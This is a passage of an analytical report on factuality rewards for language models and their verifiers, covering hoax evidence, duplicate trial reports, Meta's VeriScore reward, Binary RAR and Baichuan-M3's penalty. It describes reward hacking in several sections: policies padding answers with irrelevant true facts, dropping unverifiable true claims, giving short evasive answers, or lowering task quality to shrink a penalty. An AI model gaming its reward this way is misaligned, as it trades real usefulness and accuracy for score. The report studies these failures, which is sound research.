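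DeepSciVerify could make the same mistake, because this abstract appears to settle the claim, so the system would not go on to the full paper. Even if it did, the passages it picked as closest to the claim might not include the joke about funding. It would have a better chance with the claim that software detects bixonimania with 92% accuracy, because the confession is in the sentence right after it.

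From November 2024 the verifier could also have found the *Cureus* article. The SciFact guide counts sentences about earlier research as evidence, so a verifier that followed it would have accepted the article's passing mention as support. But a paper's remarks about other people's data are usually much weaker evidence than the data it reports itself.

The strict default does not prevent this error and can reward it. Suppose an answer about pink eyelids makes four true claims, and the verifier supports three and finds one uncertain. The strict score is 3/4, or 0.75. If the policy adds two false claims about bixonimania and the verifier supports both, the strict score rises to 5/6, or 0.83, while true precision falls from 1 to 0.67. The lenient score and the score with exclusion stay at 1.

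A verifier that searches today will find news about the hoax and should refute the claim, but most people who plant false information do not later reveal that they did so.

### Two reports of one trial

By late 2024, bixonimania had two preprints and a journal article behind it, all based on the same invention. Genuine research can also look more independent than it is, because one clinical trial often produces several papers. A verifier that counts papers may therefore overestimate how many studies support a claim.

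Suppose a verifier starts with even odds that a treatment works, and each supportive trial multiplies the odds by 4. One trial raises the probability to 80%, and a second independent trial raises it to 94%. Another paper about the first trial should leave the probability close to 80%, because any flaw in how the researchers ran the trial affects both papers.

In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make this distinction. They built 14 sets of evidence, each with one fixed medical claim, initial evidence and several possible additions. One claim is that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. The initial evidence for it is the main report of the STRIVE trial, and the model may then receive either a later analysis of STRIVE or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

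Each model did two tasks in separate conversations. In the recognition task, it received both additions and had to pick the one from an independent trial. The researchers ran this task five times with the additions in each order, for ten calls in total. In the aggregation task, the model received only one of the additions, assessed all the evidence for the claim and marked whether the addition was independent corroboration. They ran this task five times for each addition.

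Three of the original sets test this question alone. The table shows how many of the three each model recognised in all ten calls, and in how many of those it then treated the later report correctly. The second column excludes sets where the model's output was invalid.

| Model | Independent trial recognised | Same-trial report treated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
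| Ministral-3-8B | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0 of 3 | n/a |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 3 | n/a |

GPT-5.5 marked the second report from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 calls. It handled all 45 controls correctly, including exact repeats of a passage, so it was not simply counting documents. It also did well on other kinds of unsuitable evidence, such as ignoring a positive result when it concerned the wrong group of patients (for example, women with relapsed ovarian cancer instead of those on their first treatment).

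The researchers then gave the models trial identifiers and told them to group the papers by study. In two further sets, on HIV treatment and lung cancer, GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four calls in five to none, and it continued to count the independent trial. Qwen and Gemma still made the error every time. Ministral's errors fell from five to none on lung cancer, but it gave no valid answers about the same-trial report on HIV.

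The sample is small, and the researchers chose the examples deliberately, so these rates do not show how common the error is in practice. A verifier would also have to find the trial identifiers itself. Krishna and colleagues leave open whether models can group papers using ordinary publication details.

Counting one trial twice does not necessarily change the verdict. Two separate trials still support the basic claim about erenumab's effect. The error matters more if the claim is that "several independent trials" agree, or if the verifier requires two sources to confirm a claim.

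### What AI search cites for health questions

Few health pages are hoaxes, but AI search tools often cite weaker sources than an ordinary search would return. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. They compared the sources in its AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above the search results, with the top five ordinary results.

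The Overviews cited only 44.4% of those top results. They relied more on commercial publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources such as the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service. Their sources scored lower on four of six credibility criteria. A verifier that uses an AI search tool for evidence could therefore get weaker sources than one that reads the ordinary results.

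*Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources* (2026) examined health pages that ChatGPT had cited. Of these, 64.7% did not identify an author, 60.8% had no references and 70.4% had no statement that a medical professional had reviewed them.

These measures are useful for comparing large groups of pages but can't establish that a particular page is true. Four of the criteria Agnoli and colleagues used are whether a page gives its authors' credentials, its references, its dates, and its funding or conflicts of interest. The fake bixonimania trial would probably pass all four, because it has authors with medical degrees, a list of references, a publication date and a funding statement.

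Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the Overviews' statements. After correcting for errors by the checking software, they estimated that 56.7% of cited statements were supported. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its sources recommended.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 grade the answers against criteria written by doctors. They found no relationship between an answer's accuracy and the share of its statements that the cited pages supported. This suggests that support from a cited page is a poor guide to medical accuracy, though measurement errors could have hidden a weak relationship. The support-checking software matched human coders' judgments on only 81 of 100 statements, and it could score only about half of the statements in the Overviews.

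### Paid articles about shares

Financial pages can mislead a verifier when they are paid promotion. In April 2017 the SEC announced cases against 27 people and companies over investment-website articles that promoted shares. Promoters had hired writers to praise companies while appearing independent. According to the SEC, more than 250 of the articles falsely stated that the companies had not paid the writer.

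A verifier checking an optimistic claim about one of these companies could have found several articles under different names that all agreed. If it had checked whether the articles were paid for, it would have found a false denial. Company filings are a better source for past revenue, but they cannot independently confirm a prediction that a new product will sell well.

### What a list of trusted sources costs

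A developer could limit the verifier to trusted sources, such as government agencies, courts and established medical organisations. This would have excluded Medium and the preprint server, but it would also exclude many accurate pages.

Einarsson and colleagues measured a similar trade-off at Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once by searching the open web and once from a collection of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service. Five experts reviewed 449 of the answers.

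Experts reviewed 187 web-based answers and flagged at least one cited source in 65 of them (35%), almost always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged the service's own articles far less often, and only for being out of date, since the articles were from 2011–2013. But the model answered more questions with web search, because when it was limited to the service's articles it declined questions they did not cover. The study tested answers to questions instead of verdicts on claims, so it does not show how many wrong verdicts a verifier would avoid if it were restricted in this way.

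Listing trusted sites in the prompt raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%, so asking a model to prefer them is not enough. A verifier would need software that removes results from other sites before the model reads them.

The following invented figures show how the trade-off could affect 1,000 claims, 700 true and 300 false. For simplicity, the verifier never returns "refuted".

| Result | Open web | Trusted sources only |
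|---|---|---|
| True claims supported | 595 | 385 |
| False claims supported | 60 | 12 |
| True claims left uncertain | 105 | 315 |
| False claims left uncertain | 240 | 288 |
| Share of supported claims that are true | 91% | 97% |

The list prevents 48 false confirmations but also leaves 210 true claims uncertain. Many of those true claims would probably concern rare diseases, small companies or local rules, which the listed sites are less likely to cover. Under the strict default, the policy would lose credit for all 258 claims. Under the lenient default, the list would not change the reward, because an uncertain claim earns as much as a supported one, so the 48 false claims would still get full credit.

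A list of trusted sites also doesn't ensure that everything on them is accurate. The *Cureus* article was available on the NIH's PubMed Central. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier audit that flagged thousands of references in PubMed Central's open-access papers as probable fabrications. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

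Lists of individual journals are more precise but need regular updates. Ernst (2026) notes in *Cureus is a very strange journal* that Clarivate, the company behind the Web of Science index, has removed *Cureus* from its list of journals. *Cureus* has retracted about 125 papers since late 2022, but excluding the whole journal would also exclude many papers that nobody has challenged.

Journals from established publishers make mistakes too. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that *Medicine*, a Wolters Kluwer journal, had published a case report about a man whose heart was supposedly in his abdomen. Critics believed its images came from a satirical paper. The journal retracted the report a week after the coverage.

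Law has a comparable example in *Varghese*, the fake case from *Mata v. Avianca* that Westlaw and Lexis briefly added to their databases.

A developer could use the list to decide which verdicts need a second check, instead of excluding every unlisted page. The verifier would send a claim to a human expert if the open web supports it but no trusted source does. In the invented example, the expert would receive 258 claims and could restore credit to the 210 true ones and reject the other 48. For bixonimania, the expert could start with Orphanet, a European catalogue of rare diseases, where a real disease affecting 1 in 90,000 people would normally have an entry.

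## Two factuality rewards with opposite rules for missing evidence

Two training methods from 2025 use web evidence to make language models more accurate, but they treat claims without evidence in opposite ways. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, reward the share of claims that a search supports, so a claim with no evidence either way lowers the score. Chen, Asai and colleagues, at the University of Washington and two other institutions, give an answer the full reward unless a retrieved document contradicts it, so such a claim does not reduce the reward.

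### The three terms of Meta's reward

In the Meta study the policy first writes out its reasoning and then its answer. VeriScore checks only the answer, where it finds *T* claims, *F* of them supported. An answer in the wrong format earns −1. Any other answer earns

*R* = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* · 1(better than a reference answer)

The last part, 1(…), equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* control how much the second and third terms matter.

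The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. Amatya, Setty and colleagues point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) that this also gives longer answers a small advantage. If every claim has support, an answer earns 0.50 with one claim, 0.91 with ten and 0.98 with fifty.

The Meta researchers added the second term because a model can raise its precision by writing less. The logarithm makes each additional supported claim worth less than the one before. At *λ* = 0.01, an answer with fifty supported claims earns only about 0.015 more from this term than an answer with ten.

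The third term is meant to keep answers relevant, because a model could score well on the first two by reciting the same accurate encyclopedia article for every question. The judge is the model that training started from. It generates its own answer to the question and then assesses whether the policy's answer is better.

Neither of the first two terms rewards an uncertain claim. If the policy deleted the three uncertain claims from the ten-claim answer in the first section, the precision term would rise from 0.55 to 0.75 and the detail term would not change.

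### Who is Leon Wildes?

The Meta team realized in an early experiment that the reward needed a relevance term. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed, but almost none of it was about Wildes.

Wildes was well known for defending John Lennon against deportation, so evidence about him existed, but the model didn't know enough about him. An evidence gap would create the same incentive. Suppose one answer makes four true claims about a lawyer and the verifier can confirm only two. Its precision term is 2/5, or 0.40. Another answer makes one claim about the lawyer and twenty about immigration law, all supported, and earns 21/22, or 0.95. With *μ* = 0.1, the value in Meta's main model, the relevance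 bonus cannot make up the difference.

Amatya and colleagues found similar answers when they trained a model with Meta's reward but without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and explained what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. The model answered a question about a humorist called Shaolin with facts about the Shaolin Temple (0.84), and one about Rangi Te Kanawa with facts about the opera singer Kiri Te Kanawa (0.67). Restoring the relevance term would have added at most 0.1 to the reward for a better answer.

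### What Meta's reward achieved

The Meta team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, in two stages. The first was supervised training on about 3,000 prompts, each paired with the most precise of ten sampled answers. The second was reinforcement learning on another 4,000 prompts. The results below are averages over six benchmarks of long answers. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

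| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | n/a |
| After the supervised stage | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The supervised stage selected answers for precision alone, and the number of supported claims fell by a quarter, a loss of detail that the strict default makes likely. Reinforcement learning then raised both precision and detail.

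The researchers also trained versions with different weights:

| Terms used | *λ* | *μ* | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
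| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It had learned to add general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question. The relevance term largely prevented this, even though its weight was too small to matter in the lawyer example. Answers to everyday questions probably differ less in precision, so a bonus of 0.1 can often change which one scores higher. In the main model, *λ* is 0, which removes the detail term.

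Chen, Kulikov and colleagues describe the gain in precision as a 23.1-point reduction in the hallucination rate, but that rate counts uncertain claims as errors. The average number of unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, and they do not report how many of the omitted claims were false. They used VeriScore both to compute the reward and to test the model, so a model that learned to leave out true claims with little evidence online would appear more accurate.

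### An independent repeat

Amatya and colleagues repeated Meta's training with about a tenth of the steps and updated only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general questions, but the number of supported claims fell on both. A second run with the relevance term gave similar results. They treat the experiment as a test of the smaller training budget, not of Meta's full method.

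In the second run, 36% of biographies contained claims that were supported but irrelevant. This was no higher than for the other methods that produced long answers, which ranged up to about 46%. The Suarez answer shows that the reward can favour irrelevant facts, but there is no sign in this short run that training made them more common.

The same study also measured how much the score depends on the evidence source. When the verifier could use only the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search, the untrained model's supported claims fell from 12.0 to 5.5 per biography. The model trained with Meta's reward scored slightly below the untrained model when the verifier used web search, but significantly above it when the verifier used Wikipedia. As with the Ukrainian citation graph, changing the reference source changed the comparison, even though the answers being checked stayed the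 same.

Some claims also lose credit because the verifier labels them unsupported when its evidence supports them. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, using the same kind of evidence as VeriScore. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. The sample was deliberately balanced between verdicts, so these figures do not give the error rate on ordinary answers. They do suggest that a strict reward penalises some claims even when the search has found the evidence.

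### A reward of 1 unless something contradicts the answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues call their method binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, receives the question, eight passages retrieved from web pages and the whole answer, which it does not split into claims. The answer earns 0 if the verifier finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. The verifier's instructions explicitly give full marks to an answer with information that the passages do not mention, if nothing contradicts it.

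An answer with any refuted claim gets no reward, so the reward still discourages careless claims. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being contradicted, an answer with 14 claims gets the reward 49% of the time and one with 30 claims gets it 21% of the time. The policy can improve its chances by dropping the riskiest claims.

The risk of making a claim depends on the available evidence as well as on whether the claim is true. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims about a well-documented subject are false and the verifier catches 90% of the false ones. Each claim then has a 4.5% chance of losing the reward. On an obscure subject, 30% of the claims might be false, but if the verifier catches only 10% of those, the chance is 3%. The reward therefore does less to discourage the less reliable claims.

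In the conference version of the paper, Chen, Asai and colleagues state a theoretical advantage of the binary score: it makes answers with errors less likely without changing the relative probabilities of error-free answers. This follows from the standard solution for training with a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. If *P*₀(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) its reward and *β* the weight of the penalty, the ideal final probability is

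*P*₁(*y*) ∝ *P*₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

A binary reward multiplies the probabilities of all answers that score 1 by the same factor, so their proportions do not change. With a continuous reward, an answer that scores 0.9 becomes more likely relative to one that scores 0.8, even if both are accurate. Training may then change the policy's style or level of detail only because the change raises the score.

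The guarantee applies to answers that the verifier passes, which may still contain errors. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, 20% contain an error that no retrieved document contradicts, and 40% contain an error that the verifier catches. Ideal training would remove almost all of the last group, raising the share of correct answers to about 67%. The other 33% would contain errors, almost none of which the verifier could detect.

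### Results for Qwen3-8B

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B with their own reward, Binary RAR, and, for comparison, with a VeriScore reward. They measured hallucinations in long answers as the percentage of claims without support. Uncertain claims therefore counted as errors in the test, although Binary RAR had not penalized them in training. In the table, WildHallucinations has questions about a wide range of real people, places and things, many of them obscure. PopQA has short factual questions, and GPQA has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the overall quality of answers, with a correction for length.

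| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Hallucination rate, WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Average of the two | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The two rewards reduced hallucinations in long answers by similar amounts, and nearly all of the difference came from biographies. They differed more on AlpacaEval, where the VeriScore reward lowered the score by 12.5 points and the binary reward by 0.8. Training with the binary reward typically lasted 2,000 steps, but the researchers stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 because the model's other abilities were getting worse.

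After training with the binary reward, the average biography had 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Each biography therefore had about 16 fewer unsupported claims on average. As in the Meta study, some of the removed claims may have been true.

The binary reward also taught the model to abstain, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns a reward of 1. When the prompt allowed abstention, the trained model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. On the PopQA questions it answered, its accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Per 100 questions, it gave about 44 fewer wrong answers and about 2 fewer correct ones. When the prompt required a guess, accuracy was 20.6%, versus 20.2% before training, so the model had not lost the underlying knowledge.

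Under Meta's formula, by contrast, an answer without claims has *F* = 0 and *T* = 0, so its precision term is 0, the same as for an answer in which every claim is wrong. A single claim with a 20% chance of being supported has an expected precision term of 0.10, so guessing earns more than admitting ignorance.

This may not happen in practice. The VeriScore-trained Qwen3-8B also gave fewer wrong answers on PopQA without becoming more accurate when forced to guess, so it must have abstained more often. By contrast, in Amatya and colleagues' version of Meta's training, the model's abstention rate on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short questions, fell from 81% to 41%, and its wrong answers rose from 15% to 53%. But the model already behaved this way after the supervised stage, so the reward was not the cause.

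### Is leniency the reason for the difference?

The two rewards in the AlpacaEval comparison differ in more than their default for missing evidence, so the lenient default may not explain the better result. The VeriScore reward gives partial credit according to the share of supported claims, while Binary RAR scores the answer as a whole. The study also calls its baseline a VeriScore reward and mentions no relevance term. In Meta's own earlier tests, judges liked answers less when the VeriScore reward lacked that term. The drop to 42.2 is therefore weak evidence against Meta's full reward.

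Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three other designs that help to separate these differences:

| Reward | Uncertain claims | How the answer is scored | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Count against it | Share of claims supported | Vaguer or less relevant answers |
| Binary VeriScore | Count against it | 1 if VeriScore reaches 0.5, otherwise 0 | Sensitive to style, lower quality |
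| Conflict-only VeriScore | Pass | Share of claims not contradicted | Less relevant true statements |
| Rating-based RAR | Pass | Rating of the whole answer from 0 to 10 | Exploited the verifier's taste in style |
| Binary RAR | Pass | 1 if nothing contradicts the answer, otherwise 0 | Quality almost unchanged |

The conflict-only version is the closest test of the lenient default because it keeps VeriScore's claim-by-claim scoring and changes only the treatment of uncertain claims. The researchers hoped it would reduce the effect of failed searches, because every answer gets the same reward if all the retrieved documents are irrelevant. But the policy exploited it by producing correct statements that were less relevant to the question, and its AlpacaEval performance fell.

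Padding raises this score for the same reason it raised the lenient score in the ten-claim example. Under Binary RAR, an answer with a refuted claim scores 0 with or without padding, and an answer that already scores 1 cannot score higher. The all-or-nothing score therefore removes the incentive to pad that the lenient default would otherwise create.

Binary scoring alone did not preserve quality, since the thresholded VeriScore reward also lowered it. The comparison is loose, though, because an answer could pass the threshold with many unsupported claims. A closer comparison would give a reward of 1 only if every claim had support, but few long answers would pass, so most groups would contain only zeros.

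The conflict-only policy padded its answers with true statements instead of inventing facts that nobody could check. This is better than the worst case for a lenient default, in which all the added claims are false. One likely reason is that the training questions had plenty of evidence online. General statements about a familiar subject are the safest additions in that setting, because a page may contradict an invented detail. In a field where the verifier finds little evidence, inventing a detail would be almost as safe as adding a general statement.

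Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the two types of reward in *Only Say What You Know* while testing their own method. They measured VeriScore's combined score for precision and recall on five benchmarks of long answers. Both rewards raised the score by about 6.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B and changed it by no more than half a point on Qwen3-8B. On each of the four models in the main results, the scores for the two rewards were within 0.7 points of each other. This suggests that their different treatment of uncertain claims has little effect on questions that call for long answers, but VeriScore doesn't measure relevance, so it cannot detect the loss of quality that appeared on AlpacaEval.

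In one test, Chen, Asai and colleagues found that a policy trained with a weak KL penalty exploited Binary RAR by writing very short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. When the penalty is too weak, a lenient reward can therefore lead to the same loss of detail as a strict one, because an answer with almost no claims contains almost nothing that evidence could contradict.

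### Questions with too little evidence

Chen, Asai and colleagues collected the evidence beforehand to avoid searching the web during training. They took questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models, and used an existing answer to each question as a Google query. They kept up to ten web pages per question and discarded any question with fewer than three, which is often too little evidence for a reliable check.

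This is a reasonable way to reduce noise, but it also removes the questions on which the lenient default would matter most. It would probably exclude many legal questions about unpublished decisions, some financial questions about small private companies, and some medical questions about rare diseases or trials behind a paywall. The policy would then get no training in abstaining on those subjects, although it might learn to abstain on them from training on better-documented ones.

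The filter counts documents without checking whether they settle the question. A question about whether a company beat the consensus estimate could easily have ten news articles and still lack the estimate. A question about bixonimania would probably have passed the filter in mid-2024, when there were two blog posts and two preprints about it. The search also used an existing answer, so the stored pages are less likely to cover anything the policy adds to that answer, and such additions usually pass.

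Neither study trained on professional questions with restricted evidence. Meta's prompts were synthetic everyday questions, such as how credit card interest is calculated or what a DNS resolver does. WildChat may include some medical, legal and financial questions, but the researchers did not test how training affected claims whose evidence was paywalled or proprietary.

The formulas still allow a prediction. Suppose a user asks how often a drug causes a certain side effect in patients over 75, and the figure appears only in a paywalled trial report. The policy writes four answers, the number Meta used per prompt. The first three each contain eight general facts about the drug that the verifier can confirm. The table leaves out the relevance bonus and uses each study's formula for the advantage.

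| Answer | Meta's reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts and the correct figure | 0.80 | +0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| General facts and an invented figure | 0.80 | +0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| General facts only | 0.89 | +0.27 | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.62 | 1 | 0 |

Meta's reward would favour the answer that avoids the question and discourage admitting ignorance. The relevance bonus could lift an answer with a figure to 0.90, just above the evasive one, but the judge does not have the trial's text either and might prefer the invented figure. Under the binary reward, this group would not change the policy, which would remain as likely to invent a figure as before.

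The outcome could be worse if the verifier found the trial's free abstract and it gave only the rate for all patients. A verifier that missed the difference between the two groups might treat the correct figure for patients over 75 as a contradiction. The binary reward for the correct answer would then fall to 0, while the evasive answer and "I don't know" would still earn 1.

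## Baichuan-M3: a medical model penalised for uncertain claims

Baichuan-M3, an open-weight medical language model from the Chinese company Baichuan, lost reward in training for claims that its verifier marked as uncertain. The general-domain rewards in the previous section relied on everyday questions with plenty of free evidence, which medical questions often lack. The technical report, *Baichuan-M3* (2026), shows that refuted and uncertain claims both fell by almost half, but does not give the share of uncertain claims that were true.

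Baichuan introduced the penalty because of a problem with its previous model, M2, which was rewarded for meeting a list of criteria for each question. Once M2 met the common criteria, it gained a few more points by adding rarer clinical details, which made false claims more likely. Rarer details are probably also harder to check against free sources.

### Extracting and checking the claims

A model with 8 billion parameters splits each answer into atomic claims. Baichuan trained it to imitate GPT-5, which was too slow to use during the medical model's training. In a test, the smaller model found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same answers, so about a quarter of GPT-5's claims would have been exempt from the penalty. The smaller model also discards fragments with too little context to check, which could let the medical model avoid the penalty by writing vaguely.

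A search agent then looks up each claim in medical sources such as clinical guidelines. It can search several times, and it decides when it has enough evidence to label the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. Baichuan does not list the sources or say whether the agent can open paywalled papers.

### Reusing earlier verdicts

One round of training can produce thousands of claims, too many to check individually by search. But different answers to the same question share many claims, so Baichuan stores its verdicts and reuses them. The system first looks for a stored claim with identical wording. If there is none, it compares embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to find a claim that means nearly the same thing.

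As the store grew, the share of claims it covered rose from below 40% to about 80%. The Baichuan team reports that this cut external searches by about 85%. At that rate, a training run with 800,000 claims would need about 120,000 searches.

The disadvantage is that two claims with different doses can have very similar embeddings. If the store contains "supported" for a dose of 5 mg, an answer that recommends 50 mg might get the same verdict. The team says a later step, which groups similar claims, deals with this problem. But that step also relies on embeddings, so it could group the two claims together despite their different doses.

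Comparing the numbers would be a simple safeguard. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) grouped similar claims for a manual audit, but never grouped two claims if any number differed. The same rule would separate 5 mg from 50 mg, but not "once a week" from "once a day".

A stored verdict also repeats any failure of the original search. If the agent misses the evidence for a true claim once, every later answer with that claim may lose reward. Baichuan does not mention an expiry date for stored verdicts, so a verdict could remain in use after the guidelines change.

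### The penalty

The usual way to penalise hallucinations is to subtract a multiple of the hallucination rate from the task score. The Baichuan team says this allows two kinds of reward hacking. A model can pad its answer with safe facts to lower its hallucination rate, since 5 bad claims are 25% of 20 claims but 12.5% of 40. It can also become too cautious, shortening its answers and avoiding difficult reasoning.

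To discourage padding, the system groups claims that mean the same thing and counts each group once. It then gives each remaining claim *k* a weight *w*ₖ, which is its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The penalty is

*H* = Σ*w*ₖ*b*ₖ / (Σ*w*ₖ + *ε*)

where *b*ₖ is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported. The tiny constant *ε* prevents division by zero. An uncertain claim therefore costs exactly as much as a refuted one of the same weight.

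To discourage excessive caution, the penalty applies fully only when the answer already does well on its task. The task score *Q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the answer meets the criteria for the question. A gate *g* then controls the size of the penalty:

*g* = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (*Q* − 0.85) / 0.20))

*R* = *Q* − *g* · *H*

The gate is 0.007 at a task score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.993 at 0.95. It is meant to let the policy learn to give useful answers first and then learn to make them accurate.

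The team intends the weights to penalise errors in central statements more heavily than errors in marginal ones, but similarity to a sentence is a poor measure of clinical importance. A trivial fact with a sentence to itself could get a weight close to 1, while a crucial dose within a long sentence could get a much lower weight.

### A worked example

An answer to the previous section's question about a drug's side effect in patients over 75 might make five distinct claims. Three are general facts about the drug, all supported, with a weight of 0.9 each. The fourth gives the correct figure for patients over 75, but it counts as uncertain because the source is behind a paywall, and it has a weight of 0.8. The fifth gives the wrong year for the drug's approval, so it is refuted, with a weight of 0.5.

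The weights add up to 4.0, so *H* = (0.8 + 0.5)/4.0 = 0.325. If the task score is 0.90, the gate is 0.924 and the reward is 0.90 − 0.924 × 0.325 = 0.60. The table shows what the policy would gain from changing the answer.

| Change to the answer | Task score | *H* | Gate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Correct the approval year | 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
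| Delete the figure for patients over 75 | 0.90 | 0.156 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Add five other supported facts, weight 0.9 each | 0.90 | 0.153 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Delete the figure and lose 0.10 of the task score | 0.80 | 0.156 | 0.08 | 0.79 |

Deleting the correct figure raises the reward more than correcting the false date, because the figure has the larger weight. Padding an answer with distinct facts also works, since grouping only removes repetition, so the task criteria have to discourage it. Baichuan updates these criteria during training when it finds a common trick, such as needless length.

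The last row shows a side effect of the gate. Leaving out the figure makes the answer less useful, but the lower task score reduces the penalty to almost zero, so the reward rises. Around a task score of 0.85, an improvement of 0.01 raises the gate by about 0.125. If *H* is above 0.08, the increase in the penalty is larger than the improvement, and the policy gets a higher reward by doing slightly worse on the task. The results suggest this did little harm overall.

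### Results on HealthBench

The team tested the model on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. It also checked the claims in the answers. These are the results with and without the factuality penalty, alongside two other models:

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
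| Baichuan-M3 without the penalty | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 (high reasoning effort) | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The penalty lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. In a separate experiment, the team compared its method with the simple penalty on the hallucination rate. Both reduced hallucinations by a similar amount, but the simple penalty lowered the HealthBench score much more. This is good evidence that the countermeasures help, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the gate.

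Baichuan counts an uncertain claim as half an error in its headline hallucination rate, but counted it as a whole error in training. The headline rate is 3.5% for Baichuan-M3 and 3.8% for GPT-5.2. If only refuted claims counted, GPT-5.2 would have a slightly lower rate, so Baichuan-M3's lead comes entirely from making fewer uncertain claims. Half an error would be the right weight if half of the uncertain claims were false, but Baichuan does not estimate that share.

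As in the Meta study, the test uses largely the same verifier as training. The team replaced the small extractor with GPT-5 and ran a new search for every claim, which removes errors caused by missed claims and stored verdicts. But if the search agent could not find or open a paper during training, it probably could not do so during the test either, so the policy could still score better by leaving out true claims from that paper.

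### What the knowledge probes show

The team also compared the model's claims with its internal knowledge. For example, a model might give the correct dose when asked directly but a different dose in a long answer. The team classed each claim as consistent with that knowledge, inconsistent (a partial mismatch) or contradictory.

The model's knowledge was consistent with 88.3% of the supported claims and 44.9% of the refuted ones. The share for refuted claims was higher than without the penalty, which supports the team's conclusion that training reduced the errors the model made despite knowing better. The team also concludes that the remaining errors are mostly "honest errors" caused by wrong knowledge, but more than half of the remaining refuted claims did not fully match the model's knowledge.

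The team does not discuss probe results for uncertain claims. Such results could show whether the model kept the uncertain claims that matched its knowledge and dropped the others, but not which claims were true, because the model's knowledge can be wrong.

### Why the uncertain claims fell

If the supported and refuted verdicts are correct, the share of false claims was lower with the penalty, no matter how many of the uncertain claims were false. The share was between 4.68% and 8.32% without the penalty and between 2.45% and 4.52% with it. These ranges are close but do not overlap.

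What the model gave up to achieve this is less clear. The fall in uncertain claims has at least four possible explanations:

- The model stopped inventing details, so its answers became more accurate.
- It left out true details that the verifier could not confirm, such as the figure for patients over 75.
- It kept the topic but became vaguer, for example by replacing "12% of patients over 75" with "some older patients".
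- It added more supported claims, so the same number of uncertain ones made up a smaller share.

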